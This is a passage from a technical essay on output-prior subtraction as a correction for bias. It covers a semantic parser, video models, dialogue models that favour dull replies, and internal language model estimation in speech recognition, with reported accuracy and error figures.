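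| Test questions | Accuracy without subtraction | Accuracy with subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Only those where `loc_2` is correct | 100% | 91% |
| Only those where `traverse_2` is correct | 0% | 91% |
| Both, in the training proportions | 93% | 91% |
| Both, in equal numbers | 50% | 91% |

Subtracting the output prior loses 2 points if the test set resembles the training data and gains 41 if the two relations are equally common. Setting λ to 0.5 or 1 gives the same results here only because the wording is always equally informative. If `loc_2` is correct and the parser gives it a probability of 85%, subtraction lowers that to 61% at λ = 0.5 and 31% at λ = 1, so λ = 1 turns a correct answer into an error.

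Shin and colleagues tried a similar correction, visual contrastive decoding, on their video model. It compares each answer's score on the original frames with its score on noisy ones, and discounts answers that don't depend on a clear picture. Accuracy on SSv2 was 89.7% with the correction and 89.6% without it. The shortcut was still valid on SSv2, so there was little to gain from discounting it. Shin and colleagues don't report results with the correction on Perception Test, where the shortcut was less useful.

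### Dialogue models that answer "I don't know"

In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) used prior subtraction to reduce dull replies. Their dialogue models were LSTMs trained on Twitter conversations or film subtitles. For the question "How old are you?", the subtitle model ranked "I don't know" first and "Twenty-five" much lower. Only 0.45% of the training sentences contained "I don't know", but that is still a high rate for one phrase among so many possible replies. Four such stock replies made up 32% of what the model generated.

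The researchers estimated p(y) with a language model of replies that had no access to the message, and subtracted its log-probability during decoding. They tuned λ on development data to maximise BLEU against human-written replies. For a parser, a trigram model of programs would serve the same purpose as the language model of replies.

Subtracting the prior at every word sometimes produced ungrammatical replies. A language model gives fluent text a high probability, so subtraction penalises fluency as well as dullness. Suppose the dialogue model gives a natural next word a probability of 0.9 and an ungrammatical one 0.001, while the language model gives them 0.9 and 0.0005. At λ = 1, they score 0.9/0.9 = 1 and 0.001/0.0005 = 2, so the ungrammatical word wins. Li and colleagues expected values of λ below 1 to prevent this, but ungrammatical replies still occurred. They therefore subtracted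 the prior only for the first few words, which largely determine the rest of a reply.

On film dialogue, BLEU rose from 1.28 to 1.74, and the ratio of distinct words to total words more than tripled. On Twitter, BLEU rose from 4.31 to 4.86. Part of the Twitter gain may not come from subtracting the prior, since replacing the wide search over candidate replies with greedy decoding raised BLEU to 4.51 on its own.

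The Twitter test set also favoured subtraction. Its conversations were selected partly for relevance and interest, so dull replies were less likely to match the references. Even a model that weighted the prior correctly for its training data would have scored better with subtraction on this test set. Uncommon replies can also be poor ones. For example, the corrected model answered the message "I'm losing my grip" with "I'm the only one in the world."

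Li and colleagues also tested a version that avoids an explicit estimate of the prior. By Bayes' rule, subtracting λ log p(y) gives the same ranking as

(1 − λ) log p(y | x) + λ log p(x | y)

One method generated a list of candidate replies and reranked it with a second model that predicted the message from the reply. This raised BLEU on Twitter to 5.22, and human judges preferred the reranked replies to those of the original model by a small margin. The method did less well on film dialogue, with a BLEU of 1.44, because the candidate lists contained mostly dull replies.

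A later review, *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018), points out that both versions need lists of varied candidates and that the second also needs a trained reverse model. Several later methods focused on making these lists more diverse. A parser could have the same problem if the correct program never appears among its candidates.

### Replacing the prior in speech recognition

Speech recognisers learn which word sequences are common in their training transcripts, and this becomes a problem when they have to transcribe a different kind of speech. Meng, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2020), in *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition*, estimated this prior from the recogniser itself. The model combines a representation of the sound with one of the preceding words, so they set the sound to zero and used the remaining predictions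 as the internal language model. They chose the transcript y of the audio x that maximised

log p(y | x) + λₑ log p_external(y) − λᵢ log p_internal(y)

The external language model supplies a new prior based on text that resembles the test speech. The method therefore replaces the old prior with this one, as correcting for a changed output distribution requires.

Their recognisers had learned from 30,000 hours of Microsoft data, such as voice searches, dictation and meetings. The table gives word error rates for one of the two designs they tested, a recurrent neural network transducer (in percent, lower is better):

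| Test speech | Recogniser alone | External model added | Separate transcript model also subtracted | Internal model subtracted instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, clearer recordings | 8.97 | 7.53 | 6.74 | 6.36 |
| Audiobooks, harder recordings | 20.23 | 18.88 | 18.07 | 17.01 |
| Dictation | 16.16 | 15.77 | 15.64 | 14.70 |
| Meetings | 20.64 | 20.47 | 20.60 | 19.97 |

Subtracting the internal model reduced errors by 8% to 16% on audiobooks across both designs, and by 2% to 7% on dictation and meetings, compared with only adding the external model. The training data contained no audiobooks, so the gains were larger where the distribution of sentences differed more from that in training.

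Meng and colleagues tuned the weights on validation data, and the best values of λᵢ were small, between 0.03 and 0.20. Subtraction also allowed the external model to have more influence, and its best weight rose from 0.12 to 0.30 on the clearer audiobooks. The gains therefore come from the two changes together, and the experiments don't include subtraction without an external model.

The internal language model was a poor estimate of the training distribution. On data similar to the training transcripts, its perplexity was 99.4 for the transducer and 796.7 for the attention-based encoder-decoder. A separate language model trained on the transcripts reached 30.1, but subtracting it worked less well than subtracting the internal model.

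This result suggests that the output prior in the data differs from the prior a model has learned. Meng and colleagues argue that the internal estimate is more suitable because it uses the recogniser's own parameters. A separate model estimates the frequencies in the transcripts, which the recogniser may have learned only partly. Trigram counts have the same limitation for a parser.

Later work tried to improve the estimate. *Internal Language Model Training for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2021) explains that zeroing the sound is a valid approximation only if the effects of the sound and of the preceding words roughly add up, which is not guaranteed in a neural network. *Investigating Methods to Improve Language Model Integration for Attention-based Encoder-Decoder ASR Models* (2021) adds that the part of the model that processes sound may push the output in the same direction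 for every recording. This constant push belongs to the prior, but zeroing removes it, so the paper also tests an average over the training recordings in place of zeros.

*Internal Language Model Estimation Through Explicit Context Vector Learning* (2022) replaces the sound with a vector trained to make the model predict its training transcripts as well as possible, with all other parameters fixed. In *Residual Language Model for End-to-end Speech Recognition* (2022), Tsunoo, Kashiwagi and colleagues avoided subtraction during decoding by training one model to represent the difference between the external and internal language models. This model did better than internal language model estimation in most of their tests.

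*Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate* (2026) examined how much a speech recogniser benefits from a better external language model, with and without subtracting the recogniser's own prior. For external models with a perplexity below about 100, the results imply that halving the perplexity lowers the word error rate by 12% without subtraction and by 18% with it. A recogniser's own prior can therefore keep it from fully using better information about the output.

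### Applying the two tests to a parser

None of these experiments used a semantic parser, but both tests would be simple to run on the river error. The blank-input test would give T5 an empty question and the opening `answer ( intersection ( river ,`, then compare its probabilities for `loc_2` and `traverse_2`. With no question text, this would isolate the output prior better than the video experiments did. If `loc_2` got about 93%, the parser's preference would match the training counts.

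That result would show that the parser had learned the prior, but not that the prior affects its answers to real questions. An empty question is unlike anything in the training data, and when an input is unfamiliar, networks often fall back on the guess that would be best without any input. The parser might give `loc_2` 93% for an empty question and still parse "flows through" correctly.

Prior subtraction tests the parser on real questions, so a gain in accuracy would be more direct evidence of reliance on the prior than an error count is. It would show that reducing the prior's influence corrects wrong programs. As with error counts, a fair test needs as many items where the common symbol is correct as items where the rare one is, because otherwise simply favouring rare symbols could raise accuracy.

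If subtracting the prior improved accuracy on such a balanced set, that would show that the parser uses the prior, but it could be using it to the degree that suits its training data. An improvement on new questions from the training distribution would be evidence that the parser gives the prior too much weight, because subtraction could only reduce the accuracy of a parser that combined the prior and the question correctly.

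Subtracting the prior can also help distinguish a parser that never learned what "flows through" means from one whose prior outweighed what it had learned. At λ = 1, the first would give each of the two relations 50%, while the second would shift clearly towards `traverse_2`, as the parser that started at 56% for `loc_2` does.

Both results depend on an accurate estimate of the prior. If the parser gave `loc_2` 80% instead of 93% on an empty question, `loc_2` would keep a probability of 76% after subtraction in the first case, and the parser would seem to have evidence for the wrong relation when it had learned nothing about the phrase. In the second case, subtraction would raise `traverse_2` to only 76%.
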